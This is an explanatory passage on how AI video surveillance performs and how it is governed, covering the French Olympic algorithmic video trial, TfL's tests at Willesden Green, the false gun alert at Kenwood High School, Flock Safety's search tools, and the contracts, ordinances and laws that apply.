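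The Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes took part in the trial, which used about 800 cameras at some 70 places and cost nearly €900,000. The three operators in the Paris region used software from Wintics, while Cannes used a product from Videtics. Most of the results therefore concern a single product, the Wintics software.

To set up a camera, staff draw a zone on its picture and choose a rule, such as more than ten people at a density above five per square metre, or a bag with nobody beside it for a minute. When the software detects a match, it sends the person watching the screens an alert with the camera, the time and the type of event. The alert doesn't mark the part of the picture that triggered it. RATP would have liked such a marker, but SNCF preferred its staff to judge the picture without being influenced. The Sherwood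 stop gives some support to SNCF's preference, because an officer there saw the same wrong letter that the software had reported.

| Operator and period | Event | Alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Person in a closed area | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowding | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| SNCF, 56 days | Person in a closed area | 893 | 233 | 26% |
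| SNCF, 56 days | Abandoned object | 629 | 423 | 67% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowding | 401 | 42 | 10% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Movement in the wrong direction | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 3 | 43% |

The software was much better at finding people in closed areas than at finding abandoned objects. Overall figures don't show this difference, and one in the evaluation also looks wrong. The Comité d'évaluation says that more than 80% of the 989 alerts SNCF received during the Olympics were true. But SNCF counted only 660 true intrusions over all 56 days, a period that seems to include the Games. Even if all 660 happened during the Games, adding the 102 true alerts about objects and 5 about crowding gives 767, or 78% of the 989.

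Even "true" alerts were often useless. RATP counted an alert as true if the software had found what it was set to find, so an alert about a maintenance worker on a closed track counted. Only 14 of RATP's 2,085 alerts during the Olympics mattered to its security work. SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects during the Games.

| What set off the alert | Number |
|---|---|
| Station furniture | 94 |
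| Puddles, reflections and light | 35 |
| Other false alerts | 39 |
| Cleaning and maintenance equipment, correctly detected | 81 |
| Objects worth checking | 21 |

Precision was 38% if the cleaning equipment counts as a success and 8% if it doesn't. The same counting problem arises when a plate reader correctly reads the plate of a recovered car that is still on the hot list.

More seriously, the software sometimes mistook people who were sitting or standing still, especially homeless people, for abandoned objects. It also missed abandoned bags when a stranger stopped beside them, because it couldn't tell the stranger from the owner. This was partly because the law barred the software from recognising individuals, to protect their privacy.

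### Why a passenger can seem to be on the track

Perspective caused many false reports of intrusion. In a camera's flat image, a passenger standing safely on the platform can cover part of the track behind them. If staff have marked the track as a closed zone, the software may report that the passenger is in it.

RATP's cameras hang about 2.6 m above the platform and slightly less than 3 m from its edge. Suppose that a camera is 2.85 m from the edge and a passenger stands half a metre from it, directly between the camera and the track. The passenger is then 2.35 m from the camera, measured along the floor. A line from a camera at height *H*, through a point at height *h* on a person at distance *d*, reaches floor level at a distance of

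d × H / (H − h).

For a point 46 cm above the floor, this gives 2.35 × 2.6 / 2.14, or about 2.85 m, which is the platform edge. So everything above the passenger's knees overlaps the track in the picture.

A designer can reduce these errors by checking only whether the bottom of the box, where the feet should be, is inside the zone. But crowds hide feet, and someone sitting on the platform edge is in danger even though most of their body is over the platform. The French operators had to redraw their zones over several events. SNCF also had trouble with passengers getting on and off trains, and at an Olympic venue on the river Marne the software mistook branches, animals and insects for intruders.

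Weather caused other errors. Staff had set up the cameras in sunshine, but the Olympics began in heavy rain, and operators had to switch some cameras off for a time. Before the state chose its suppliers, a national laboratory had tested the competing products on specially made videos, but the products performed differently in the street. Laroca and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested plate-reading models on unfamiliar plate designs.

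### Guns, fires and fallen people

The Paris police and the city of Cannes also used the software to try to detect fires and people who had fallen. It mistook car lights, illuminated signs, and fountains at sunrise or sunset for fires. In Paris it confused a person on the ground with almost any object of the same size, so police dropped this use before the operational phase. In Cannes it mistook the pavement for a person lying down.

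Only Cannes tested gun detection, at its film festival in May 2024. Outstretched arms and people scratching their noses set off false alerts, and the software missed some of the guns that police officers carried, particularly those held close to the body. Wintics had decided not to offer gun detection because it didn't consider its software good enough, and the interior ministry made detecting weapons an optional use for similar reasons.

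The results improved later in the year, after Cannes chose cameras mounted lower and adjusted the settings with Videtics. At the Christmas market, the software found the weapons of soldiers on patrol and a toy gun won at a fairground stall, but it still confused guns with bag straps and pushchairs. The evaluation has no separate count of gun alerts or missed guns, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Part of it may have come from a higher alert threshold, which would probably also have made the software miss more guns.

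Cannes treated the toy gun as a success, which is reasonable, because police would want to look at it. But it also shows a general limit of detecting objects in a single picture. An object's size in the image is proportional to

real size ÷ distance,

so a toy half as long as a real gun produces an outline of the same length at half the distance. The detector can't weigh the object or tell plastic from steel.

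Pictures cause the same difficulty, because a portrait on the side of a bus can produce almost the same pattern of pixels as a face at one of its windows. A face detector cannot be expected to reject the portrait unless its training data included posters labelled as background. The T-shirt in Bath was a similar case, because the letters were real but were not on a number plate.

Several frames, or a second camera, can help distinguish a real object from a picture of one. When the viewing angle changes, the nose of a real face moves relative to the ears, while every part of a portrait stays on the same flat surface. A second viewpoint wouldn't help distinguish a solid toy gun from a real one, because the toy also has depth.

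### One alert every 30 seconds

The French ministry's rules left every decision to a person, but how well that safeguard works depends on the number of alerts. The 17 cameras at the Cannes festival produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days, or about one every 30 seconds, for a single police officer per shift. The officers processed 25,639 of them, none of which required anybody to go and look, and left more than 11,000 unprocessed.

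An officer who receives thousands of useless alerts has good reason to stop checking them carefully. Cannes and Videtics reduced the number of useless alerts in later trials, and officers told the committee that the system had become much easier to use.

Few alerts led to action at the scene. SNCF counted seven interventions, four of them during the Olympics and Paralympics, and the Paris police credited one to the software. RATP's video staff passed 62 cases to its security control room, and staff went to the scene in some of them. The committee warned against judging the system by interventions alone, since checking a doubtful situation on screen can also prevent trouble. That is fair, but it makes the system's benefit hard to measure.

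### An experiment extended to 2030

The French Senate reviewed the trial in February 2025 and found the results too limited and fragmentary to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. It saw several reasons to continue the trial, including support from all the operators.

In April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down an early attempt to extend the experiment. Parliament had added the extension to a transport security bill, and the council ruled it out because the two were unrelated, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) recalled in a submission to the council. Parliament later extended the experiment to the end of 2027.

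The RIPOST law of 18 August 2026 then extended it to the end of 2030. According to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026), the law also lets police use the software around particularly exposed buildings and places open to the public, even when no event is taking place. The interior minister still has to publish the list of sites.

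Each authorisation for a permanently threatened site can last three months and be renewed, whereas the 2023 law set a maximum of one month. La Quadrature du Net, which opposes the technology, warns in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that repeated renewals could make the surveillance almost permanent. Lawmakers accepted the system for large events and it can now be used to monitor a building on an ordinary day, which is a clear case of function creep even though parliament approved every step.

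Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »* reports that in the debate, the Socialist senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie told the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, that the software didn't work for crowd movements or weapons and gave uneven results for abandoned objects. Nuñez called it an indispensable tool that merely helps staff who have to watch many screens. His argument fits the intrusion results better than those for abandoned objects, where at least two in three alerts were false.

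### Fare dodgers, bicycles and raised arms at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) tested similar software on the cameras at Willesden Green Underground station. Journalists and researchers learned about the results from partly redacted internal documents. *AI CCTV analysis at Willesden Green*, a railway forum discussion, quotes an analysis of these documents.

One task was to detect people who evaded fares by jumping over the ticket barriers, crawling under them or following another passenger through. To provide training examples, TfL staff searched several hours of video by hand and labelled the cases they found. The software produced 3,802 fare-evasion alerts in June 2023 and more than 26,000 over eleven months.

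The high number of alerts could come from many fare dodgers or many mistakes, though according to the quoted analysis it is a sign that the software had become good at the task. Some alerts were certainly mistakes. Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers* (2024) reports that the system flagged children following their parents through the barriers.

A child following a parent closely through a ticket gate looks much like a fare dodger following a stranger, and a camera can't see whether the child may travel without a ticket. TfL changed the settings to stop the system counting children, but that requires the software to estimate who is a child. If it does this by height, it may also ignore short adults.

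The system also checked for bicycles, because passengers may not take ordinary ones onto the trains. It couldn't reliably distinguish them from folding bicycles, which are allowed. The consequences of such a mistake would normally be mild for the cyclist.

Aggression was much harder to define. TfL trained the software to find people with both arms raised, on the theory that this is common during aggressive incidents. Even if the software detected this pose perfectly, the result would be a poor measure of aggression, because it would flag people who were waving or stretching and miss someone who made threats with their hands in their pockets.

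The same cameras could be used to collect fares, enforce a rule about bicycles and look for signs of violence. Each purpose needs different evidence and a different response, so approval for one shouldn't count as approval for the others. A false alert about violence could bring police, while one about fare evasion may lead to a ticket check.

### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. According to The Banner, a local news organisation, he had eaten crisps and put the empty packet in his pocket. Minutes later, police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, but found only the packet.

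The school's cameras used gun-detection software from Omnilert. In Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the school system, the police and a county councilman published a timeline of what followed the alert.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department official reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
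| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local police station |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Human reviewers cancelled the software's mistaken alert within about two minutes, but the principal reported it 11 minutes after the cancellation. Other administrators receive both alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes", so they can learn of a possible gun before anyone has checked the picture. By the time the report reached the officers on patrol, it described an armed person rather than an unconfirmed computer alert.

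As in the 2009 San Francisco stop, the error spread when one person passed the alert on to another. Baltimore County could have avoided the problem by notifying other staff only after the reviewers had confirmed a gun. That would delay the response to a real emergency by a minute or two. Another solution would be to require the police dispatcher to check the alert's current status before sending officers.

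WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that the officers had doubts, though police defended the response. The Banner reports that the school system decided to retrain its staff.

Maryland's inspector general for education later found that the software had reacted to the movement of Allen's hand rather than to the packet, The Banner reports. This is compatible with what Allen told a local television station, quoted by CNN, that he was holding the packet with "two hands and one finger out". The false alerts in Cannes also came from people's arms and hands. A detector that has learned to associate guns with a certain posture may find a small or partly hidden gun more easily, but it will also react to the posture when there is no gun.

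The inspector general found no sign of racial bias in the alert. Allen is Black, and his family and others had suspected bias, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. One alert can't show whether the software makes more mistakes about Black students. To find out, investigators would have to compare false alert rates for students of different races on the same cameras over the same period.

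The system caused another false alarm in November 2025 at nearby Parkville High School, according to Hoodline's *False alarm at Parkville High School questions AI security* (2025), which cites a local television report. Two incidents aren't enough to calculate an error rate, which would also require the number of cameras and the hours they ran. The Cannes trial tested the same task under official supervision, but it used another company's software, so it doesn't show how accurate Omnilert's is.

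Guns in schools, like wanted cars on the road, are so rare that most alerts will probably be false. Suppose a school system has 1,000 cameras and each gives one false gun alert a year, which would be a very good result for a single camera. Reviewers would then receive nearly three false alerts a day. If a visible gun passed a camera once a year and the software detected it, only about one alert in 1,000 would be true. Even if reviewers cancelled 99% of the false alerts, they would still send police to ten harmless situations a year.

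### Missed events and time on watch

The French operators often chose strict settings, which reduce false alerts but can also make the system miss real events. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it received no alerts of this type during the Games. Cannes set a high threshold for crowding and received no crowding alerts at the festival.

| French operator | False alerts | Missed events | Time on watch |
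|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Counted for each use | Not counted | 300 video streams, 20 days |
| SNCF, six events | Counted for each use | Searched incident reports afterwards and found none | Up to 300 cameras at once, 56 days |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Counted for each use | One check, at the committee's request | Varied by site |
| Cannes, film festival | Described | Some police guns, not counted | 17 cameras, 13 days |

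SNCF's search could find only events that somebody had reported. SNCF examined serious crowding at the Gare de Lyon in Paris on 30 July 2024, but none of the cameras set to detect crowding had a suitable view. Such a case doesn't count as a software error, although a passenger might reasonably say the system had missed the crowd.

The Paris police checked one day at the venue on the Marne. The software had detected two police patrols entering a closed area, and these were the only patrols that day, but a system that finds only 22% of patrols would also detect both about one time in 20.

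Adjusting for monitoring time allows a rough comparison of alert volumes. RATP's trial produced 516 false alerts from 300 streams over 20 days, or about one per camera every 12 days. Cannes had 168 alerts of all kinds per camera per day. The operators looked for different events and used different settings, so these rates don't show which company's software was better. Willesden Green station averaged about 80 fare-evasion alerts a day over eleven months, and TfL would have to check a sample of them to know how many were right.

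The committee had wanted staff to stage events, for example by leaving a bag or walking into a closed area, and check whether the software raised an alert. Such a test takes little effort. If the software detected all of 30 staged intrusions, the operator could be 95% confident that it finds at least 90% of similar ones. Staff would have to vary the light, the weather and the size of the crowd, because the software works best when a bag is alone on an empty floor.

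## Detection and search abilities beyond reading plates

Transport for London used the cameras at one station to look for fare dodgers, bicycles and signs of violence. Flock's products also now do much more than read plates. A detection model, a sales brochure and a police search are evidence of different things, but Flock's critics often cite them interchangeably.

| Question | Main evidence | Finding about Flock | What remains unknown |
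|---|---|---|---|
| What can a model detect? | Software taken from a camera | One plate reader could find people as well as vehicles | Why Flock put the person detector there |
| What does the system store? | Files on the camera; company documents | Pictures, plate text and vehicle attributes | What Flock's servers keep about people |
| What can users search for? | Product documents; interface code | Vehicles by appearance and, on video cameras, people by appearance | How often the results are right |
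| What have users searched for? | Search logs | Hundreds of searches for people | What the searches found and what police did next |

The recovered plate reader has a person detector, but that doesn't prove that police could search its pictures for people. Josh Thomas, Flock's communications chief, denies that they can, and writes in *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program* (2026) that only the company's video cameras allow such searches.

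Detecting people can also serve a purpose other than tracking them. In a brochure for its plate readers, Flock Safety advertises "People Detection" and illustrates it with an alert about after-hours activity in a parking lot. Such an alert requires distinguishing a person from a cat, but not recording who the person was. This is a plausible reason for the detector, though the brochure doesn't show that the recovered camera used it that way.

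### Finding a car by its appearance

Vehicle Fingerprint is Flock Safety's name for searching by a vehicle's appearance. The company's presentation to New Mexico legislators lists make, body type, colour, racks and temporary plates. Its *Vehicle Fingerprint Technology* adds damage, alterations, and covered or missing plates, and the brochure also lists decals and bumper stickers. Flock's newer product pages, such as *Video Cameras*, call it Vehicle Signature.

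The software takes these details from the picture, "not car registration data", according to a Flock Safety (2025) document for the Californian city of La Habra. Police can therefore look for a car with no plate or a stolen plate. But if the software mistakes a dark blue car for a black one, it has no registration record to correct the error. Colour is probably least reliable at night, when most plate cameras depend on infrared.

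Each extra filter shortens the list of results but makes the search more likely to miss the wanted car. Suppose the software gets the make right 95% of the time, the colour 90% and the body type 95%. If the errors are independent, a search that uses all three filters finds the car 81% of the times it passes a camera (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95). These rates are invented, because Flock's published figures cover plates, vehicle counts and vehicle types, but not colour, damage or stickers. A car can also match the description and still be the wrong one, as with the red Alfa Romeo in San Diego.

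Police can also search for vehicles that seem to be moving together and run what Flock calls a "multi geo search", according to the 2024 presentation that Schneier quotes. The name suggests a search for vehicles seen at several places. If 2,000 of a hypothetical city's 100,000 cars passed each of three crime scenes around the time of the crime, and the three groups were unrelated, about 40 cars would pass any given pair of scenes by chance, but on average fewer than one would pass all three. Narrowing the list this way could save a detective weeks of work. But the routes of commuters and delivery drivers overlap far more than chance would predict, so a car seen at all three scenes may belong to somebody who works nearby.

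### Typing a description of a person

In August 2025 Flock announced a tool that finds images and records from requests in ordinary language, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). Flock Safety's product page for its free-text image search, *Flock FreeForm*, lists "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" and "dark SUV with rear bumper damage" as examples.

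A detector can only choose from its list of classes, but free-text search has no such list. The product page doesn't explain the method. In a common design, one network turns the text into a list of numbers, a second network does the same for each picture, and training teaches them to give similar numbers to a picture and its description. The software then ranks the pictures by how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

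similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The request "person with a yellow backpack" becomes (0.6, 0.8), and the system holds three pictures. A person with a yellow backpack, at (0.8, 0.6), has a similarity of 0.96 to the request. A person in a yellow jacket, at (0.28, 0.96), scores 0.94, and a grey car, at (1, 0), scores 0.60. If nobody with a yellow backpack had passed, the yellow jacket would come first unless the designer had set a threshold that excluded it. That threshold would be hard to choose because the jacket scores almost as high as the backpack.

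This kind of software can find a campaign sticker even if nobody created a category for political stickers, so the company has to restrict requests. Thomas writes that slurs and people's names return no results, and he gives "Star of David" and "Japanese flag" as examples that should also return nothing. A request that touches on freedom of speech, religion or assembly triggers a warning, and if the officer continues, the search goes to a superior for review.

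The same description can also trigger future alerts. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, which summarises a WIRED investigation of the interface code, describes a watch list that monitors part of a city through video cameras until somebody matches a description such as "person wearing scrubs". Outside a hospital, that description fits hundreds of people, whereas a plate on a hot list normally belongs to one car. According to the article, the interface warns officers about AI mistakes but gives them no way to judge how inaccurate the results are. Officers can rate the results, which may improve the ranking, but their ratings can't measure how many matching people the search missed because officers never see those pictures.

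TechRadar also writes that free-text searches need a full video camera. Thomas agrees about searches for people, but the product page lists vehicle results from plate readers too. An agency that has only plate readers may therefore be able to search for a vehicle by describing its bumper sticker.

### Cameras that turn to follow people

Flock Safety's Condor is a video camera that can pan, tilt and zoom. The security features that the company sells with it include Guardian Mode, which, according to Flock, "automatically detects and locates people and vehicles" in view and takes detailed pictures of them. Police Magazine also lists alerts for people who gather in closed areas after hours.

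A security lapse provided the clearest evidence of what the cameras do. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reports that anyone could watch live video from at least 60 Condor cameras, download 30 days of footage and change settings, all without a password. The reporter stood in front of two of the cameras in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself on his phone. On other streams, cameras zoomed in on a woman walking her dog and followed a man through a car park.

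Software can follow a person without knowing who they are by comparing the person's box in one frame with the boxes in the next. Somebody 50 cm wide who walks across the picture at 1.4 m/s moves 14 cm between frames if the camera takes ten a second. The old and new boxes share 36 cm of a combined width of 64 cm, so their overlap (IoU) is 0.56. The software can then treat both boxes as the same person and turn the camera to keep the new box in the middle. If two people cross paths, it may continue with the wrong one.

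Connecting a person's appearances on different cameras is harder because the boxes no longer overlap. 404 Media's journalists watched a man on rollerblades pass one camera in Brookhaven, Georgia, and minutes later recognised him themselves on another. Free-text search could help an officer make the same connection by finding other pictures of a man on rollerblades.

### What police have typed into the search box

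404 Media reviewed search logs and found that American police had used Flock at least hundreds of times to look for people, with requests such as "person on skateboard" and "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras, and some mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* quotes one of these searches, for a "white woman wearing grey shirt, blonde hair", which also described her shorts and shoes.

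"At least hundreds" is a minimum, and the share of all searches that concern people can't be calculated from it. The logs record requests, some of which may have returned nothing, and don't show whether a search was justified. A victim's description of a robber might well include hair colour, clothes and apparent race. Searching for people by political symbols is harder to explain as ordinary police work, because a symbol could reveal a person's beliefs even if no crime is involved.

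Many published logs come from Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects them through public-records requests. Its March 2026 analysis, *Who Is Flock Intelligence?*, examines 606 searches of cameras in Dunwoody, Georgia, by an account named "Flock Intelligence" between August and December 2025. It classes the account as Flock-affiliated and not a police agency. Just over 80% of the searches used FreeForm, and another 24 used a category called "convoy", presumably the search for vehicles moving together.

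| Request in the Dunwoody log | Response |
|---|---|
| "vehicle with trump bumper sticker" | Warning |
| "a car with a british flag" | Warning |
| "vehicle with a Falcons logo" (an American football team) | Allowed |
| "yellow backpack", limited to people | Allowed |
| "car with two occupants" | Blocked |
| "crazy looking car" | Blocked |

Have I Been Flocked concludes that political searches went ahead after a warning. This matches the policy Thomas described a month later, except that he would expect a search for a national flag to return nothing. The rules may have changed in the meantime, or the software may have applied them inconsistently.

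Testing seems a more likely explanation than secret surveillance, although the website considers it unlikely because the searches continued for months, some for the same Mercedes or for armoured trucks. The account first appears in August 2025, the month Flock announced a product with the same name, and a request about a sports logo is a sensible comparison for one about a politician. Thomas also writes that Dunwoody had given Flock permission to test and demonstrate its software there. But he names only two searches, so his explanation doesn't cover all 606. Even a harmless test on live cameras also searches pictures of real residents.

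Most of the known misuse involved ordinary plate searches. EFF found hundreds of searches between June 2024 and October 2025 in which officers typed terms for Romani people, often without mentioning any suspected crime. In data from Danville, Illinois, 404 Media found more than 4,000 lookups that local and state police made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. The ACLU of South Dakota (2026) reports that a federal agency used plate readers to identify people at a gun show. These are cases of function creep, in which agencies used existing cameras and software for new purposes.

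### How far a log deters misuse

Flock's main answer to misuse is that its system records every search. The company says each record contains the username, date, time, purpose and search terms. Neither 404 Media nor EFF could have found the searches described above without such records.

A log doesn't stop anyone from searching. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a police chief in Braselton, Georgia, looked up the plates of a woman and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times, according to Have I Been Flocked. He faced charges of stalking, harassment and misuse of plate readers, and died before trial. A weekly count of searches per plate could have revealed the pattern much earlier, while a reviewer who read a random sample of individual searches might have seen nothing odd.

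Logs are also reliable only if users make honest entries and don't share accounts. Have I Been Flocked's *Reports* lists an analysis for finding accounts that are active 16 or more hours a day, which suggests that several people share them. In the Dunwoody data, the searcher's name and the case number were hidden. Flock may know who made a search even when the city that uses the cameras can't find out.

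Flock has removed the searched plates and the written reasons from its more recent audit logs, according to Have I Been Flocked. 404 Media reports that Flock has also accused the website's creator of endangering officers and the public by publishing the data. Publishing a plate number can harm the vehicle's owner, so there is a case for hiding it from the public, but auditors still need the full entry. If newer logs show fewer suspicious reasons than older ones, that may only be because Flock removed the reasons.

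### OS Investigate and searches by movement

In August 2026, WIRED reported on OS Investigate, a Flock tool that searches for vehicles or people whose movements fit a given pattern. The reporters reconstructed its interface from files anyone could reach through Flock's login pages. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* and Gizmodo's *Flock's New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates* describe WIRED's findings.

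The interface contained 69 prewritten prompts (requests to the AI system), which officers can edit. Of the prompts that WIRED examined, 19 concern patterns, and 14 require no plate, name or physical description. An officer supplies a place, a time period and a behaviour.

| Prompt | What it asks for | Who else might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Find witnesses | The vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood over the past 14 days | People who live there |
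| Find repeat visitors | Vehicles that went to three or more shops in three days | People doing their shopping |
| Examine people with arrests | The homes of people arrested more than twice in two years, with a detailed report on three of them | People whom no court convicted |

*The prompts as The Next Web and Gizmodo describe them. The last column gives examples of innocent matches.*

To estimate how many vehicles the shopping prompt might return, suppose that cameras near shops see 20,000 local vehicles, that each makes an average of one shop visit in three days, and that visits follow a Poisson distribution. The chance of a vehicle making three or more visits in that time is then 1 − e^−1 × (1 + 1 + 0.5), or about 8%, so the search would return around 1,600 vehicles. Requiring a match with a second record, such as an old arrest, shortens the list but does not show that the remaining drivers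 did anything wrong. If the software instead looks for any coincidence among many records, chance matches become more common.

According to The Next Web, the tool can connect vehicle records with arrest records, police case files, emergency calls and commercial identity databases, then attach a name, address, relatives and online accounts to a plate. Gizmodo reports that the tool filters out buses, articulated lorries, trailers and company vans, which leaves mostly private vehicles. Officers must give a reason, but the form doesn't appear to require any particular length or detail.

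This evidence is weaker than a search log. WIRED's reporters built a mock-up but never used the tool itself. They couldn't see the instructions that Flock gives the AI model or the checks on its servers, which might block some of these requests. The code shows what Flock was designing, but not whether the results are accurate or whether police have acted on them.

Flock told WIRED that OS Investigate is in development with a small group of police partners, that it is separate from the plate-reading product and that it may change before release. The company didn't dispute the features. The separation matters for a city's contract, since the city might have to buy the tool separately and could refuse, but it matters less to drivers, because the tool uses the movements that plate readers record. Flock was already offering police one kind of search by movement in 2024, for vehicles travelling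 together. A year before WIRED's report, Stanley (2025), of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), objected that Flock had begun to generate suspicion from driving patterns.

Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* reports opinions from WIRED that are more mixed than its headline suggests. Buchodi, the pseudonymous researcher who helped with the reconstruction, thought the tool could flag many innocent activities but might be quite useful to investigators. A serving police officer was "slightly uncomfortable" with the search for witnesses but wanted police to have every available tool. Chad Marlow, an ACLU lawyer, worried that officers could lead the AI by asking it to find criminal patterns instead of asking whether there were any.

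Finding a witness is a good reason to search, and a detective who knows the time and street of a real crime could get useful names from such a list. But the prewritten prompt doesn't require the user to specify a crime. A designer could require a case number and a narrow period around the incident and still keep most of the benefit.

### "Cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals"

In November 2026, three months after WIRED's report, the FAQ in Flock Safety's *Safety Is a Fundamental Right* still included the sentence "Flock cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals." The company often makes this claim only about plate readers, for which it is easier to defend.

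The evidence supports the company's claim that it does not recognise faces. The newsrooms found no facial recognition in use on the recovered camera, and FreeForm searches by clothing and other visible features. Police can, however, identify a vehicle's registered owner by looking up the plate, and OS Investigate could add the owner's relatives and telephone number. The company also sells Condor, a camera that turns to keep a person in view. This is tracking in the ordinary sense, so the claim that the company does not track people is false unless "track" means only following a named person.

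Elsewhere, Flock Safety makes a more careful claim about plate readers alone, denying that they "continuously track people or vehicles". Its other *Safety Is a Fundamental Right* page denies that plate readers recognise faces, infer race or religion, or predict crime. These statements could all be true of the plate readers while police use other Flock products to search for a person by appearance, so a councillor would need to ask about the whole platform to know what the city is buying.

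### When a system outgrows its approval

A council may approve cameras to find stolen cars and later discover that police can use the system to look for people in T-shirts. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted by Jalopnik, calls this "a classic bait-and-switch". The criticism is fair where the ability was added after the vote, but less so for bumper stickers, which Flock disclosed in the document for La Habra in 2025.

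New abilities added through software updates are easy to miss because no one has to install anything on the street. Flock's subscription includes "lifetime hardware and software enhancements", which a city normally wants because an update might also fix misreads. Updates can also add safeguards, such as the filters Flock Safety (2025) introduced in November 2025, which are meant to prevent plate searches for purposes that the law or an agency's policy forbids. These filters probably have to rely on the reason the officer types. They can block a search when the officer enters "immigration", but may allow it if the officer enters "investigation" instead.

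Flock responds to worries about function creep by saying that local agencies decide who has access and whether to share their data. Agencies do have that control, but the police department usually exercises it, so it protects residents only if someone outside the department can see what has changed. On 13 August 2026, the company announced further safeguards, including deletion after seven days by default, automatic lockouts for unusual activity and, by the end of the year, a case code for every search. Security Management points out that customers must enforce many of these changes. The Next Web adds that Flock designed the safeguards for searches that a person starts, whereas OS Investigate can generate leads automatically.

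The accuracy of these searches and detections has received less attention than their effect on privacy. An officer can check a plate reading such as APX55Y against the car. "Suspicious driving pattern" has no correct answer, and even "heavy-set" depends on who is looking. For clothing or stickers, testers could label a few thousand ordinary pictures, run a fixed set of requests, and count both the wrong results and the matches the search missed. They should include requests that have no correct match and report results for night pictures separately.

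### Contracts, ordinances and laws

Existing controls deal with new features and accuracy in very different ways.

| Control | New features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | Whatever the city negotiates | Whatever the city negotiates |
| Local surveillance ordinance, as in Oakland | The council must approve uses it has not approved before | No fixed minimum |
| State plate-reader law, as in California | Covers plate data; may not cover searches for people on video | Agencies must describe how they ensure accuracy and correct errors |
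| Data-protection assessment, as in Britain | Required before processing that is likely to be high-risk | Data must be accurate, but there is no minimum rate for software |
| EU AI Act | A change in a high-risk system's intended purpose can require a new assessment | Suppliers must declare the accuracy of high-risk systems |

A contract can be the most exact of these controls. A city could require Flock to keep every new feature switched off until the council approves it, to supply error rates for each attribute, and to give auditors complete logs. But the city has to think of these terms in advance and be willing to lose the supplier. The ACLU of South Dakota counted more than 55 localities that had ended contracts with Flock by July 2026. Los Angeles police let their agreement lapse that month but were soon renegotiating it.

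An ordinance applies regardless of what the supplier's contract permits. Oakland's requires council approval before police use existing surveillance technology for a new purpose or in a new way. This should cover an update that adds a feature for finding people to cameras approved for another reason, but the rule works only if someone tells the council about the update. Seattle's annual compliance reviews could catch such changes.

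State laws often date from a time when plate readers did little more than read plates. California's Senate Bill 34 of 2015 defines the technology as a searchable database made by cameras and software that convert plates into data. Using a Condor camera to find a man in a cowboy hat does not obviously fit this definition. The law requires an agency's policy to describe reasonable measures to ensure that plate information is correct, but it sets no maximum error rate. Six states require officers to verify an alert before a stop, but that rule has no clear equivalent for a pattern of shop visits.

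Limits on sharing data have proved hard to enforce, a problem separate from whether cameras read plates or stickers correctly. Illinois prohibits police from sharing plate-reader data for immigration enforcement, as Reason magazine notes, but officers elsewhere searched Danville's cameras and gave immigration as the reason. Danville's mayor denied that his own police had broken the rule. In California, 404 Media found police using Flock to investigate an immigration protest, and noted that agencies there are legally responsible if they choose to share data with other states. The state's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon over such sharing in October 2025.

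Courts have mostly considered whether police may collect or search the data, as in the dispute over Norfolk's Flock cameras. A judge has also ruled one Flock search unconstitutional, according to 404 Media. Such rulings can restrict a search by movement, however accurate the results, but they don't require a supplier to measure the search's errors.

British law requires police to assess the risks before they begin high-risk processing of personal data, so they should write an assessment before using software to search for people. Because the police write it themselves, the assessment is more useful as a record of what they intended than as a check on whether the software works.

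The EU AI Act shows how a law can regulate these abilities directly, though it doesn't govern Flock's cameras in American streets. It bans systems that use people's biometric data to infer their race, religion or political opinions. Biometric data come from the body, such as a face or a way of walking, so this rule would probably allow a search for a party's sticker on a car. The Act also bans predictions, based solely on profiling, that somebody will commit a crime. A tool like OS Investigate might avoid that ban because an officer assesses the results, but software that profiles people during investigations counts as high-risk. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, a supplier must state the software's accuracy in its instructions.

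France's law on Olympic surveillance was narrower and in some respects stricter, because it set an end date and required a public evaluation. Parliament therefore had the false alert counts when it extended the trial. An American council could ask for the same kind of counts before voting to renew a contract for free-text search.
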